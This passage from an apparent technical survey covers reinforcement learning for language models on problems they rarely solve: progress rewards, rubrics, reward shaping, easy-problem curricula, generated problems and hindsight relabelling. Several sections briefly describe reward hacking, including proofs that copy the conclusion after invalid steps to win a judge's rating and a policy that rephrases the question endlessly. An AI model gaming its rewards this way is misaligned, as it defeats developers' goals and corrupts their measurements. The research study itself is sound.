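Continuations are no more likely to succeed, on average, than fresh attempts, because at any depth the average of $V$ over the policy's partial solutions is the overall success rate $p$. Suppose a developer measures $V$ at ten points in each of 16 rollouts, with nine continuations at each point. At $p = 0.0001$, these 1,440 continuations contain 0.14 successes on average, the same as 1,440 complete rollouts, though continuations are shorter and so take less compute. Good intermediate points are also rare, because the share of rollouts that ever reach a point with $V \ge v$ is at most $p/v$. At $p = 0.0001$, at most one rollout in a thousand reaches a point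 from which the policy succeeds at least 10% of the time.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) makes the same objection, that such rewards are not really dense if they depend on some continuations succeeding. It also reports that these methods failed on a graph task (described in the next section).

### Borrowing another model's judgement

A step score based on the policy's own success rate adds no new information, even when successes are common. The policy gradient already weights each step, on average, by how much the step changes that rate. Adding $\alpha$ times this change as a reward multiplies the average update by $1+\alpha$ without changing its direction. VinePPO helps because it measures the change more accurately.

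Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore measure progress with a different policy, which they call the prover. The prover tries to finish the problem from the point before each step and from the point after it. The change in its success rate is the step's reward, which is added to the outcome reward. Running the prover throughout training would take a lot of compute, so they train a verifier to predict these changes.

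The prover mustn't be too weak or too strong. A weak prover fails no matter which step it starts from, and a very strong one always succeeds, so both give every step a score near 0. In a toy task where the policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens, only provers of moderate strength helped. Training with one of them reached 100% accuracy within 350 iterations, while training with the outcome reward alone was ineffective.

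A convenient prover is the policy itself, given $K$ attempts from each point and needing only one success. Its success rate is then the policy's pass@$K$ from that point. With $K = 4$, a step that raises $V$ from 1% to 3% raises the prover's success rate from 3.9% to 11.5%, so the step earns nearly four times the reward it would get from the change in $V$ alone. But if $V$ is 0 before and after the step, so is the prover's success rate. On a problem that the policy never solves, useful step scores have to come from another model that can finish some of the policy's partial solutions but not others.

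Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Progress rewards raised accuracy by over 7 percentage points more than outcome rewards did, and matched their accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for training both models, so the prover doesn't have to be better at mathematics than the model being trained.

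They also looked at problems that the starting model had failed 256 times. Training with progress rewards solved substantially more of these than training with outcome rewards. This is encouraging, although a model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a success rate of about 1% on it. As Rohatgi and colleagues showed, accurate step scores can make the search for a solution exponentially faster, but on the hardest problems there may be no prover accurate enough to provide them.

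### Sub-questions and rubrics

Exam problems often come in parts, each building on the one before. An overseer who has the answers could give a third of the reward for each part of a three-part problem. This would help as long as some rollouts in a group solved more parts than others. Once every rollout solves the first two parts and none solves the third, all the rewards are 2/3 and the advantages are 0 again.

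Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, collected 151 three-part problems that each introduce an unfamiliar mathematical concept. Although they present sub-questions as a source of intermediate reward, their method doesn't award marks for them. It puts solutions to the first two parts into the training prompt as hints (a technique covered in the section on guided attempts) and grades only the third part, which is usually a proof. A language model acting as judge decides whether the proof is correct, using a human-written reference, and rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. If the rating is $q$, the reward is

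$$r = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\, q/4) & \text{if the proof is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A wrong proof gets 0 however well the judge rates its reasoning. The ratings therefore only distinguish between correct proofs, and a group with no correct proofs still gets all zeros.

Tu and colleagues deliberately gave up partial credit for wrong proofs. The third part typically states the claim to be proved, so a model can copy the conclusion and fill the space before it with invalid steps. When they removed the rule that wrong proofs get 0, the judge rated 34.2% of wrong responses 3 or higher. In a group where every proof was wrong, these ratings would have been the only signal, and training would have reinforced whichever proofs the judge rated highest.

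Removing the rule also lowered accuracy from 45.65% to 39.13%. This is weaker evidence than the ratings because the test set has only 46 problems, and the gap is only three problems.

Another of their experiments suggests that most of the improvement came from the content of the hints and little from the ratings. They kept the judge and the reward formula but gave each problem the hints from a different problem. Across three models and three benchmarks, the results were about the same as for plain GRPO. With relevant hints, one 7-billion-parameter model went from 19.57% to 34.78%.

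A rubric, which lists specific points a response should cover, might give safer partial credit than an overall rating, because a criterion like "treats the case where $n$ is zero" is harder to satisfy with padding than "reasons well". Sun and colleagues propose using rubrics, step checkers and proof software to extend their approach to mathematics and science, but their experiments cover only programs with tests. A judge that can't reliably recognise a correct proof is also likely to misjudge parts of one. A later section discusses how policies learn to exploit such errors.

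### When partial credit changes the goal

Even an accurate partial reward can teach the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment described in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

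In the slides' small version of the problem, the cyclist loses 1 point for every move and gains a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. Moving forward therefore gains 2 points and moving back loses 1, so the cyclist can collect points forever by going back and forth without arriving. If moving back also takes away the 3-point bonus, the round trip loses 2 points and the incentive to repeat it disappears.

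Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. Let the potential $\Phi(s)$ be any function that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ should be

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards, usually 1 for language models. They proved that a reward of this form never changes which policies are best. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy look best, unless something more is known about the task.

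When $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is 0 at the end of every attempt, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The total reward for every attempt at the same problem changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the attempts stays the same.

Progress rewards have this form, with the prover's success rate as the potential. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step with the success rate itself instead of the change in it. With strong provers, the policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. A strong prover can still succeed after a useless rephrasing, so every rephrasing earned a high reward, just as the cyclist earned a reward on every forward stretch of the circle.

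But these rewards are safe because they cancel over an attempt, so they don't help when the attempt gets a single total score. Under GRPO with an outcome reward, the remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, is the same for every rollout in the group, so subtracting the group's average removes it. The extra reward can help only if the training method credits each step separately. Setlur and colleagues credit each step with its own change in the prover's success rate, without subtracting the changes that follow. The 1999 guarantee then no longer applies directly, so their analysis also requires that the steps that help the prover aren't too different from those that help the policy.

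The share of tests passed is not a potential-based reward, because it changes an attempt's total score. A fully correct program still gets the highest possible score, but the reward can favour a policy that never writes one. Suppose one policy always passes exactly 90% of the tests, while a riskier policy passes all of them half the time and 40% otherwise. The safe policy averages a reward of 0.9 and the risky one 0.7, although their pass/fail success rates are 0 and 50%.

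Switching to the pass/fail reward after a warm-up, as Sun and colleagues did, restores the original goal. A long warm-up can still cause the loss of coverage described earlier, because it makes the risky approach rarer.

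## Training on easier problems

A developer can keep the pass/fail reward and add easier problems to the training set, instead of changing the reward with novelty bonuses or partial credit. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on easy ones can also change its success rate on a hard one.

A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let $p_e$ and $p_h$ be the success rates on an easy and a hard problem, and let $g_e^+$ and $g_h^+$ be the average score functions over successful rollouts on each. A plain policy-gradient step on the easy problem, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the parameters by $\eta\, p_e\, g_e^+$. Because $\nabla \log p_h = g_h^+$, this step changes the hard problem's success rate by

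$$\Delta \log p_h \approx \eta\, p_e\, \langle g_h^+, g_e^+ \rangle.$$

A step on the hard problem itself changes it by $\eta\, p_h\, \lVert g_h^+ \rVert^2$. Suppose the success rates are 30% on the easy problem and 0.01% on the hard one, and the two vectors have the same length but are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.01. Training on the easy problem then raises the hard problem's success rate 30 times as fast as training on the hard problem does. If the cosine is −0.01, training on the easy problem lowers that rate 30 times as fast as training on the hard problem raises it. Easy problems can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the easy and hard problems require similar changes to the model.

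Easier problems help most clearly when they teach a skill that the hard problem also needs. A model that can reliably carry out a ten-token operation no longer has to find those tokens by luck, so it has fewer choices to get right.

### Finding a path through a star graph

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this on a task their model could not do at all, first in a blog post and then in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. The task is to find a path in a star graph, which has a central node with several branches. The prompt lists the graph's connections and names the node at the end of one branch, and the model must write the path from the centre to that node. In a small example with three branches, the answer is 4, 2, 7, where 4 is the centre and 7 is the named node.

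The task requires no outside knowledge, and its difficulty is easy to adjust. The hard version has 10 branches of length 10, which makes 91 nodes if the centre counts as the first node of every branch, as in the small example. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained for up to 1,000 steps, with five rollouts per problem.

Prakash and Buvanesh first tried four training methods on these graphs alone:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation
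- VinePPO, which scores steps by the policy's own later success
- progress rewards, which score steps by a prover's success
- best-of-N fine-tuning, which, like pass@k training, aims for at least one success in several attempts

All four finished with a success rate of zero. They all worked on graphs with three branches of length 3, where the model started at about 20%, so a basic programming error probably doesn't explain the zeros.

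The two step-scoring methods still failed after about five times as much training. VinePPO had no signal to learn from because every continuation failed. For progress rewards, Prakash and Buvanesh then supplied provers that could already solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the step scores were now nonzero, but the policy still never solved a test graph and often filled its response with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers' approach to the graphs was too different from the policy's. This failure is more informative than VinePPO's because the policy received a signal that didn't help.

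Best-of-N fine-tuning failed for a different reason. It penalises failures more heavily as they become more likely, and when almost every attempt failed, these penalties also drove the model to repeat characters. A stronger KL penalty stopped the collapse, but the model still didn't learn. The method even failed on graphs with five branches of length 5, which Dr. GRPO can solve.

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data, mixing the hard graphs with smaller ones in equal proportions.

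| Graphs added to the hard ones | Outcome on new hard graphs |
|---|---|
| None | No successes |
| 5 branches of length 5 | About 85% solved |
| 2 branches of length 5 | Not solved |
| 5 branches of length 2 | Not solved |
| All three smaller kinds | Solved |

In the two mixtures that failed, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Its written reasoning shows why it failed on the hard half. When the easy graphs had two branches, it learned to try both and then commit to an answer. When the easy graphs had branches of length 2, it could look up the answer in the list of connections, so it never learned to go back and try another branch.

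A developer often can't tell in advance which easy problems will teach the right procedure, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available size. The mixture of all sizes worked even though two of its three smaller sizes didn't help on their own.

They explain the result in terms of skills. On the 5-by-5 graphs, the model learns to follow a branch to its end without inventing nodes, return to the centre, and try the next branch. On a larger graph, it can then search over these whole operations instead of individual tokens.

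A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose the model has to visit every node beyond the centre, which means 20 nodes in a 5-by-5 graph and 90 in a 10-by-10 graph. If it handles each visit correctly 90% of the time, it solves about 12% of the small graphs but only about 1 in 13,000 of the large ones. Training on the small graphs can raise its reliability to 99% per visit, and it would then solve about 40% of the large graphs without having earned a reward on any of them.

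Something close to this happened in the experiment. The prover that reached 65% accuracy on the hard graphs had trained only on 5-by-5 graphs. Adding hard graphs to its training data raised its accuracy to about 85%, so most of the improvement came from the smaller graphs alone.

The evidence for training on easier problems comes from one artificial task and one small model. The method requires easy problems that the model can already solve sometimes. Prakash and Buvanesh mention in their blog post that imitating a stronger model's successful solutions also worked on this task, although reinforcement learning then starts from that model's way of solving it.

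### When easier problems slow down harder ones

Qu and colleagues found that adding easy problems hurt training on hard competition mathematics. They compared training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems with training it on the same problems plus 256 easy ones, which the model initially solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster at first but levelled off with fewer of the hard problems solved. The result was worse still when the model initially solved about 60% of the added problems. Adding 1,000 easy problems lowered single-attempt accuracy on the hard set even further.

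| Training problems | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

In the last two columns, however, training on the mixtures gave clearly better scores than training on the hard problems alone. These columns cover AIME and HMMT (the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament), which are separate tests, whereas the hard set contains the same problems the model trained on. Qu and colleagues attribute the better scores to the easy problems being similar in difficulty to the tests. Adding easy problems therefore made the model better at mathematics overall but worse at the problems it had always failed.

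Dilution may explain part of the loss. With 1,000 easy problems added, hard problems make up a fifth of the training set. If both runs use the same number of rollouts, each hard problem gets about a fifth as many attempts.

### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to ray interference, in which the model improves first on problems where it already succeeds, at the expense of problems it rarely solves. Schaul and colleagues found this effect in small decision problems.

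The calculation from the start of this section shows how little conflict this takes. When a model trains on both problems at once, the hard problem's success rate changes by

$$\Delta \log p_h \approx \eta\left(p_h\, \lVert g_h^+ \rVert^2 + p_e\, \langle g_h^+, g_e^+ \rangle\right).$$

Suppose the success rate is 0.57% on the hard problem and 30% on the easy one, as in the experiments by Qu and colleagues, and the two vectors have equal length. A cosine below −0.019 between the vectors is then enough to make the hard problem's success rate fall. Once the model has mastered the easy problem, that problem's gradient fades and the success rate on the hard problem can recover, but only slowly from its lower starting point.

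To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues ran an experiment with two problems, one hard and one easy. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it usually got zero reward until one lucky success, and then it learned quickly. They then added an easy problem whose text was either very similar or very dissimilar to the hard one, as measured by the base model's internal representations. The similar and dissimilar easy problems had about the same starting success rate, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the results.

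When the easy problem was dissimilar to the hard one, the model mastered it quickly but learned the hard problem much more slowly than when it trained on the hard problem alone. The paper gives conflicting results for the similar problem. According to the main text, it slightly sped up learning on the hard problem, but according to a figure caption, learning took many more steps than with the hard problem alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a dissimilar problem can interfere with learning, but not that a similar one helps.

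### Why the two results differ

No experiment directly compares the two settings, so any explanation is an inference. The most plausible one is that the star graphs all need the same procedure at different sizes, while two competition problems may have little in common beyond being mathematics. The star-graph results support this, since the smaller graphs helped only when solving them required the full procedure. The programming experiments by Sun and colleagues also support it, since only the related family of practice problems helped.

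The initial success rates also differed. The hard star graphs never produced a reward, so there was no progress for easy graphs to disrupt. The hard mathematics problems had an average success rate of 0.57%, which was enough for training on them alone to work fairly well, and adding easy problems could slow that progress.

The measurements also differed, since Prakash and Buvanesh tested on new graphs, while Qu and colleagues found losses on training problems. A fairer comparison would keep the difficulty of the easy problems fixed, vary how much of the solution procedure they share with the hard ones, and test on new problems of both kinds.

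### Letting the model choose its problems

A developer can order the problems by hand or use an autocurriculum, in which the model's results determine what it trains on next. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much an autocurriculum can save.

They assume that every problem has one correct answer, that the verifier never makes a mistake, and that some model in the set under consideration solves everything. The richness of that set is $d$, roughly the number of independent yes-or-no choices that distinguish its members. On every problem, the base model must write the complete correct solution with probability at least $1/C_{\mathrm{seq}}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of rollouts needed to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ then falls as follows:

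$$\frac{d\, C_{\mathrm{seq}}}{\varepsilon} \;\longrightarrow\; d\, C_{\mathrm{seq}} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $d = 100$, $C_{\mathrm{seq}} = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this reduces the number of rollouts from 100 million to about a million. The formula from Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu has the same form, in which the term for finding correct responses is added to the term for accuracy instead of multiplied by it.

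The method is boosting, a standard way to combine several mediocre models into an accurate one. The learner trains a model that is right on three-quarters of the problems and uses the verifier to find the ones that model gets wrong. It trains the next model mainly on problems where one more vote could change the final outcome. After a number of rounds proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the models vote on each answer. Each round needs about $C_{\mathrm{seq}}$ rollouts on each of about $d$ problems. On the rest, the learner only checks whether the existing models already get the answer right.

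The same idea reduces the number of worked solutions an expert must provide from about $d/\varepsilon$ to about $d$. Rajaraman and colleagues describe *DAPO*'s filtering as a rough practical version of this selection. But choosing among existing problems doesn't make a hard problem easier. If the base model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, $C_{\mathrm{seq}}$ is at least a trillion, and the algorithm in effect gives up on such problems.

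### Building long solutions from short ones

The second part of the work removes that barrier for a special kind of problem. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, study computations that apply one unknown rule again and again:

$$s_t = \pi^*(s_{t-1}, w_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after step $t$, $w_t$ is the next input, and $\pi^*$ is the rule. For example, the task could be to keep a running total on a clock face, where the state is the hand's position and each input is the number of hours to add. The model receives a starting state and $T$ inputs and must give the final state.

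Suppose the base model can handle blocks of $B$ steps but not all $T$ steps. If it gets each block right half the time and the problem has 40 blocks, it solves the full problem about once in a trillion attempts. The algorithm instead samples attempts at the first block until the verifier confirms the block's final state, then starts the second block from that state, and so on. Each block takes two attempts on average, so the whole problem takes about 80 block attempts.

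This supplies the correct state at the end of each block, and the algorithm uses those states to train a model on short problems. Small errors add up when the model chains its answers together. A chain of 40 blocks is wrong at most a quarter of the time if each block is wrong at most once in 160. Boosting achieves this accuracy on the blocks, and another round of boosting reduces the error on the full problem to $\varepsilon$.

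The theorem bounds the number of calls to the verifier, again ignoring logarithmic factors, by about

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + \frac{T}{B}\, d\, C_{\mathrm{ans}}^{(B)} + d\, C_{\mathrm{seq}}^{(B)}.$$

The base model gets the final state of a block right with probability at least $1/C_{\mathrm{ans}}^{(B)}$, and every state in the block right with probability at least $1/C_{\mathrm{seq}}^{(B)}$. Both quantities depend on the short length $B$, whereas training directly on the full problem depends on coverage at length $T$, which can be exponentially worse.

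In a related setting, the learner can request the correct state at any step. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the number of requests it needs grows more slowly than any power of $T$. Labelling every step of each training example requires a number of labels at least proportional to $T$.

The saving depends on the verifier being able to check the state after any block. The problem is therefore like the combination lock that clicks at each correct digit, except that each click covers a whole block. A verifier that could check only the final state of the full problem wouldn't be enough for this algorithm.

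The theory also assumes that every step follows the same deterministic rule and that the current state contains everything the next step needs. Any piece of a long problem is then a valid short problem, so a series of easier problems always exists. Searching a star graph comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. A competition proof usually doesn't, because its steps call for different ideas and a line from the middle may not make sense as a separate problem.

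### Generating problems at the edge of ability

A fixed set of easy problems also stops being useful once the model has mastered them. If a program can generate the problems, it can keep producing new ones at the right difficulty. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) uses generators with adjustable settings. In an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, for example, the settings control how many numbers the model must combine, how large they are, and what range the target comes from.

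The method looks for settings that produce problems the model solves sometimes but not reliably. If $s$ of the $n$ rollouts on a problem succeed, its score, which the paper calls regret, is

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[s \ge 1] - \frac{s}{n}.$$

A problem with one success in eight scores 0.875, and a problem with zero or eight successes scores 0. Averaged over many groups, the score equals pass@$n$ minus the success rate $p$. For $n = 8$, this average is highest when the success rate is about 26%. The score uses rollouts that GRPO needs anyway, so calculating it takes almost no extra compute.

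The method keeps a collection of settings and picks those with high scores more often. It adds new settings by choosing them at random or by slightly changing one already in the collection, which Faro and colleagues call mutation. It mutates settings of intermediate difficulty most often. The method therefore doesn't need to know beforehand which settings are harder, and it can find solvable problems similar to ones it already uses.

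The largest gain was on a task that involves calculating exact probabilities of dice rolls. After 500 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 71.8% accuracy with the new method, compared with 33.3% for the best method that used a fixed collection of settings. *DAPO*'s filtering reached 25.4% with the same number of rollouts. On the hardest group of dice problems, the new method reached 20.7%, while the standard comparison methods stayed below 5.5%.

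Faro and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version, on dice problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed collection, chosen by score | 31.2% |
| Random new settings, chosen by score | 33.5% |
| Mutated settings, chosen evenly, equal mutation rate | 47.1% |
| Mutated settings, chosen by score | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

Random new settings added little by themselves, probably because most were either too easy or impossible. Small changes to useful settings made the largest difference. This fits the star-graph result, since similar settings are likely to need the same skills on problems of slightly different sizes.

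Gains were smaller on other tasks. After 200 training steps, the method scored 50.9% on Countdown, compared with 44.7% for the next best method, and 45.2% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, compared with 41.1%. The Sokoban gains came mostly from easier puzzles, and the advanced ones remained largely unsolved. The method also needs a program that writes problems and checks the answers, which rules out most research questions and nearly all practical work.

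### When the model writes or marks the problems

Without such a program, the model could write its own easier problems, mark its own answers, or do both. Marking its own answers is a serious weakness. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model can learn by marking its own answers to existing puzzles. In each puzzle, some people always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the model has to work out who is who. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and then tested on puzzles with up to eight.

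The model graded each of its answers several times, and training used only the answers whose grades largely agreed. The model then learned to prefer the answers it had graded as correct. The grades play the same role as rewards in GRPO, though the training method is different.

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round with its own marks | 40.7% |
| Repeated rounds with its own marks | 44.1% |
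| Easy-to-hard curriculum with its own marks | 44.8% |
| Training with true answers | 53.3% |

Ordering the problems from easy to hard added less than a point over repeated rounds, well within the variation between test runs. Replacing the model's marks with true answers added much more. A larger model, with 12 billion parameters, reached 52.8% by revising its answers after its own feedback, close to the 53.6% reached with true answers. A model with 1 billion parameters improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. Self-marking therefore seems to need a model that can already judge answers fairly well, and that ability is harder to find on problems the model almost never solves.

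SOAR, which Sundaram and colleagues introduced in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026), relies less on the model's own judgement. One copy of the model, the teacher, writes practice problems with answers, and another copy, the student, trains on them. The teacher is rewarded only for how much the student improves on a small set of real hard problems with known answers, not for how plausible the practice problems look.

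Sundaram and colleagues tested SOAR on mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, and the practice problems helped the student start solving some of them. Whether a practice problem was clear and well constructed mattered more than whether the teacher's answer to it was correct. This suggests that a model can write useful stepping stones to a problem it can't solve. But the method takes a lot of computation, because a student must be trained to calculate the teacher's reward. It also depends on reliable marking of the real problems, and the student must occasionally solve one for the teacher to receive a useful signal.

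AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, applies the idea to one hard problem at a time. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When ordinary search fails, a language model generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and simplified or more general versions. AlphaProof then trains on these variants along with the original, and learning from the proofs it finds for easier variants can enable it to prove the original. Hubert and colleagues describe this procedure in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025).

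With this method, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the one the fewest contestants solved. All the variants come from the same problem, so they are more likely than random easy problems to share useful steps. The training also doesn't have to preserve performance on anything else. Lean checks every proof, so AlphaProof can't earn a reward for an invalid one, even if the variant is irrelevant or false. However, people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, some solutions took days of computation, and the next hard problem needs its own variants and training run.

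## Learning from failed attempts in hindsight

The methods in the previous section need a supply of easier problems. A failed attempt can sometimes provide an easier problem, because it may have achieved something other than its goal. Suppose a user asks a web-browsing agent for a hotel under $100, and the agent finds that the cheapest one in town costs $120. The run fails at the original task but succeeds at "find the cheapest hotel in town". Relabelling replaces the original task with the second one and trains the policy on the run as a success.

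### Hindsight Experience Replay

The best-known version of relabelling comes from robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces it with a puzzle about a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the policy has $n$ flips to turn a random starting row into a random target row. The policy receives a reward of −1 after every flip that doesn't produce the target.

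With 40 bits, one attempt passes through at most 41 of about 1.1 trillion possible rows, so an untrained policy has at most a 1 in 27 billion chance of hitting the target. A novelty bonus doesn't help, because there are far too many rows to visit. But every attempt ends on some row, and its flips are a correct way to reach that row. The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Choose a starting state and a goal $g$, and run the policy with both as input.
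2. Store each step of the attempt in a memory, with the goal and the reward.
3. Choose one or more goals $g'$ that the attempt did reach, such as its final state.
4. Store each step again with $g'$ in place of $g$ and recalculate the reward. The step that reached $g'$ now earns 0 instead of −1.
5. Draw a random batch of steps from the memory and update the policy.

The update in the bit-flipping experiment comes from DQN, which learns an estimate $Q(s,a,g)$ of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ with goal $g$. It moves each estimate towards

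$$r_g + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Flipping a bit has the same effect whatever the goal is, so a stored step stays valid when the goal changes.

The policy has to take the goal as an input. Otherwise, relabelling an attempt that ended at 0110 would teach the policy to go to 0110 whatever the target was. With the goal as an input, the policy can learn to flip any bit that differs from the target, and can apply this rule to targets it has never reached. DQN alone solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits, and DQN with relabelling solved it for up to 50.

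The bit-flipping puzzle suits relabelling unusually well, because the goals reached by accident are almost as hard to reach as the intended ones. On average, fifty random flips of a 50-bit row leave about 22 bits changed, while a random target differs from the start in 25.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box. DDPG, a related algorithm for continuous movements, failed at all three tasks on its own. Adding a count-based novelty bonus helped it make some progress on sliding only, while adding relabelling let it solve all three almost perfectly. Relabelling also helped when every attempt had the same goal, though the robot learned faster with varied goals. When the reward was based on distance to the target, a form of partial credit, DDPG solved none of the tasks, with or without relabelling. Under that reward the robot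 sometimes learned not to touch the box, perhaps because clumsy pushes reduced its reward.

The best results came from relabelling each step with four or eight new goals, chosen from states that the same attempt reached later. Using more than eight gave worse results because too little of the training data kept its original goal.

### Relabelling the runs of language agents

A language model already takes its goal as an input, because the prompt states it. Working out what a failed attempt achieved is harder. The 2017 algorithm requires a function that takes any state and returns a goal achieved in it, and such a function exists for some arithmetic puzzles. Suppose a model is asked to make 24 from 3, 5, 8 and 9 and writes (9 − 5) × 8 − 3. A program can calculate that this equals 29 and change the target in the prompt to 29. The developer also has to deal with any reasoning that mentions 24,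 or the model will learn to aim for a target that isn't in the prompt.

Most mathematics problems have no such function. If the answer to a competition problem is 113 and the model gives 97, there is usually no obvious other problem that the same reasoning solves.

For tasks described in ordinary language, another model can write the new goal. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) applied this to WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 3,000 failed runs and 500 successful ones on training tasks. Then gpt-4o-mini discarded runs with serious faults, such as invented observations, listed what each remaining run had found, and wrote a request that the run would fully satisfy. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked the request against the run. Normally both gpt-4o-mini and Qwen had to be at least 50% confident in the match. This produced 2,144 new training examples for about $3.

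Ding then trained several models to imitate the successful and relabelled runs. The training also made each relabelled run more likely under its new request than under its original one. Qwen2.5-7B had the following success rates on 200 separate test tasks.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
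| *AgentHER* with random requests for the failed runs | 20.4% |
| *AgentHER* without the confidence threshold | 22.3% |
| Full *AgentHER* | 26.5% |

Across four models and two benchmarks, the full method beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Training with random requests also beat training on successes alone, so the improvement isn't all due to accurate relabelling. Some of it probably comes from the extra examples of how to operate a website.

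This is imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, and the agent that produced the data had also succeeded hundreds of times. The results show that failed runs contain useful training data, but they don't show that relabelling can teach a policy that never succeeds to do so.

### Relabelling during reinforcement learning

Relabelling is harder to combine with a policy gradient than with DQN. GRPO assumes that the policy sampled each rollout from the prompt used in training, but a relabelled rollout came from a different prompt. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) corrects for this by weighting steps by how much more or less likely the actions are under the new goal than under the original one. On the bit-flipping puzzle with 8 bits, one version found good policies more than 400 batches sooner than training without hindsight, but those policies got worse with further training. With 16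 bits, hindsight made learning stable and efficient.

For step $t$ of a rollout with actions $a_i$ and observations $o_i$, the exact weight is a product over all the steps so far:

$$\prod_{i \le t} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid o_i, g')}{\pi(a_i \mid o_i, g)}.$$

If each action is 20% less likely under the new goal, the weight after 100 steps is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, so the rollout contributes almost nothing to the update. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a median weight of $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$ in their robot experiments, and training with these weights did worse than plain GRPO. They instead use only the current step's ratio, which had a median of 0.94. This introduces some bias but makes the updates much less erratic.

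The policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When a group of rollouts has a low average reward, the method picks a failed rollout at random, and a model that can interpret video writes an instruction describing what the robot did. If the model answers that the robot did nothing of interest, the method discards that rollout. The same model then scores every rollout in the group against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for unclear. All the rollouts must share one instruction because GRPO compares their rewards. Training then combines the GRPO objectives for the relabelled group and the original task.

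A real robot arm had to put a green container in a bowl, starting from a policy with a 0% success rate. The robot often picked up a roll of tape instead, so the relabelled instructions included "pick up the tape". After 160 rollouts, the policy trained with relabelling succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 22% for plain GRPO. Since plain GRPO also raised the success rate, the policy must have succeeded occasionally during training.

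The simulated task of closing a microwave door tests the zero-reward case more directly. Plain GRPO stayed at 0% success, while the policy trained with relabelling reached 60% by step 60 and eventually 94%. It learned partly from rollouts with labels such as "Pull the microwave door open", which is the opposite of the goal but involves the same door. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups and left everything else unchanged, success fell from 94% to 0%. Accurate labels were therefore essential on this task, although random labels still gave part of the benefit in *AgentHER*.

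On a wider set of simulated tasks that the starting policy could sometimes do, relabelling matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the rollouts. Relabelling depends on varied failures, since a robot that repeats one useless movement gives the relabeller nothing to describe. It may also help keep failures varied. In the microwave task, the robot trained with plain GRPO ended up repeatedly reaching for the same mug, while the robot trained with relabelling kept handling objects in different ways.

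### Learning from feedback on the original task

If a failed attempt achieved nothing worth relabelling, the developer can keep the original goal and use information about what went wrong. *RELACE* (2026) does this for agents by adding a run's final outcome to the prompt afterwards. It then measures how much this changes the probability that the policy gives to each action it took, without sampling anything new.

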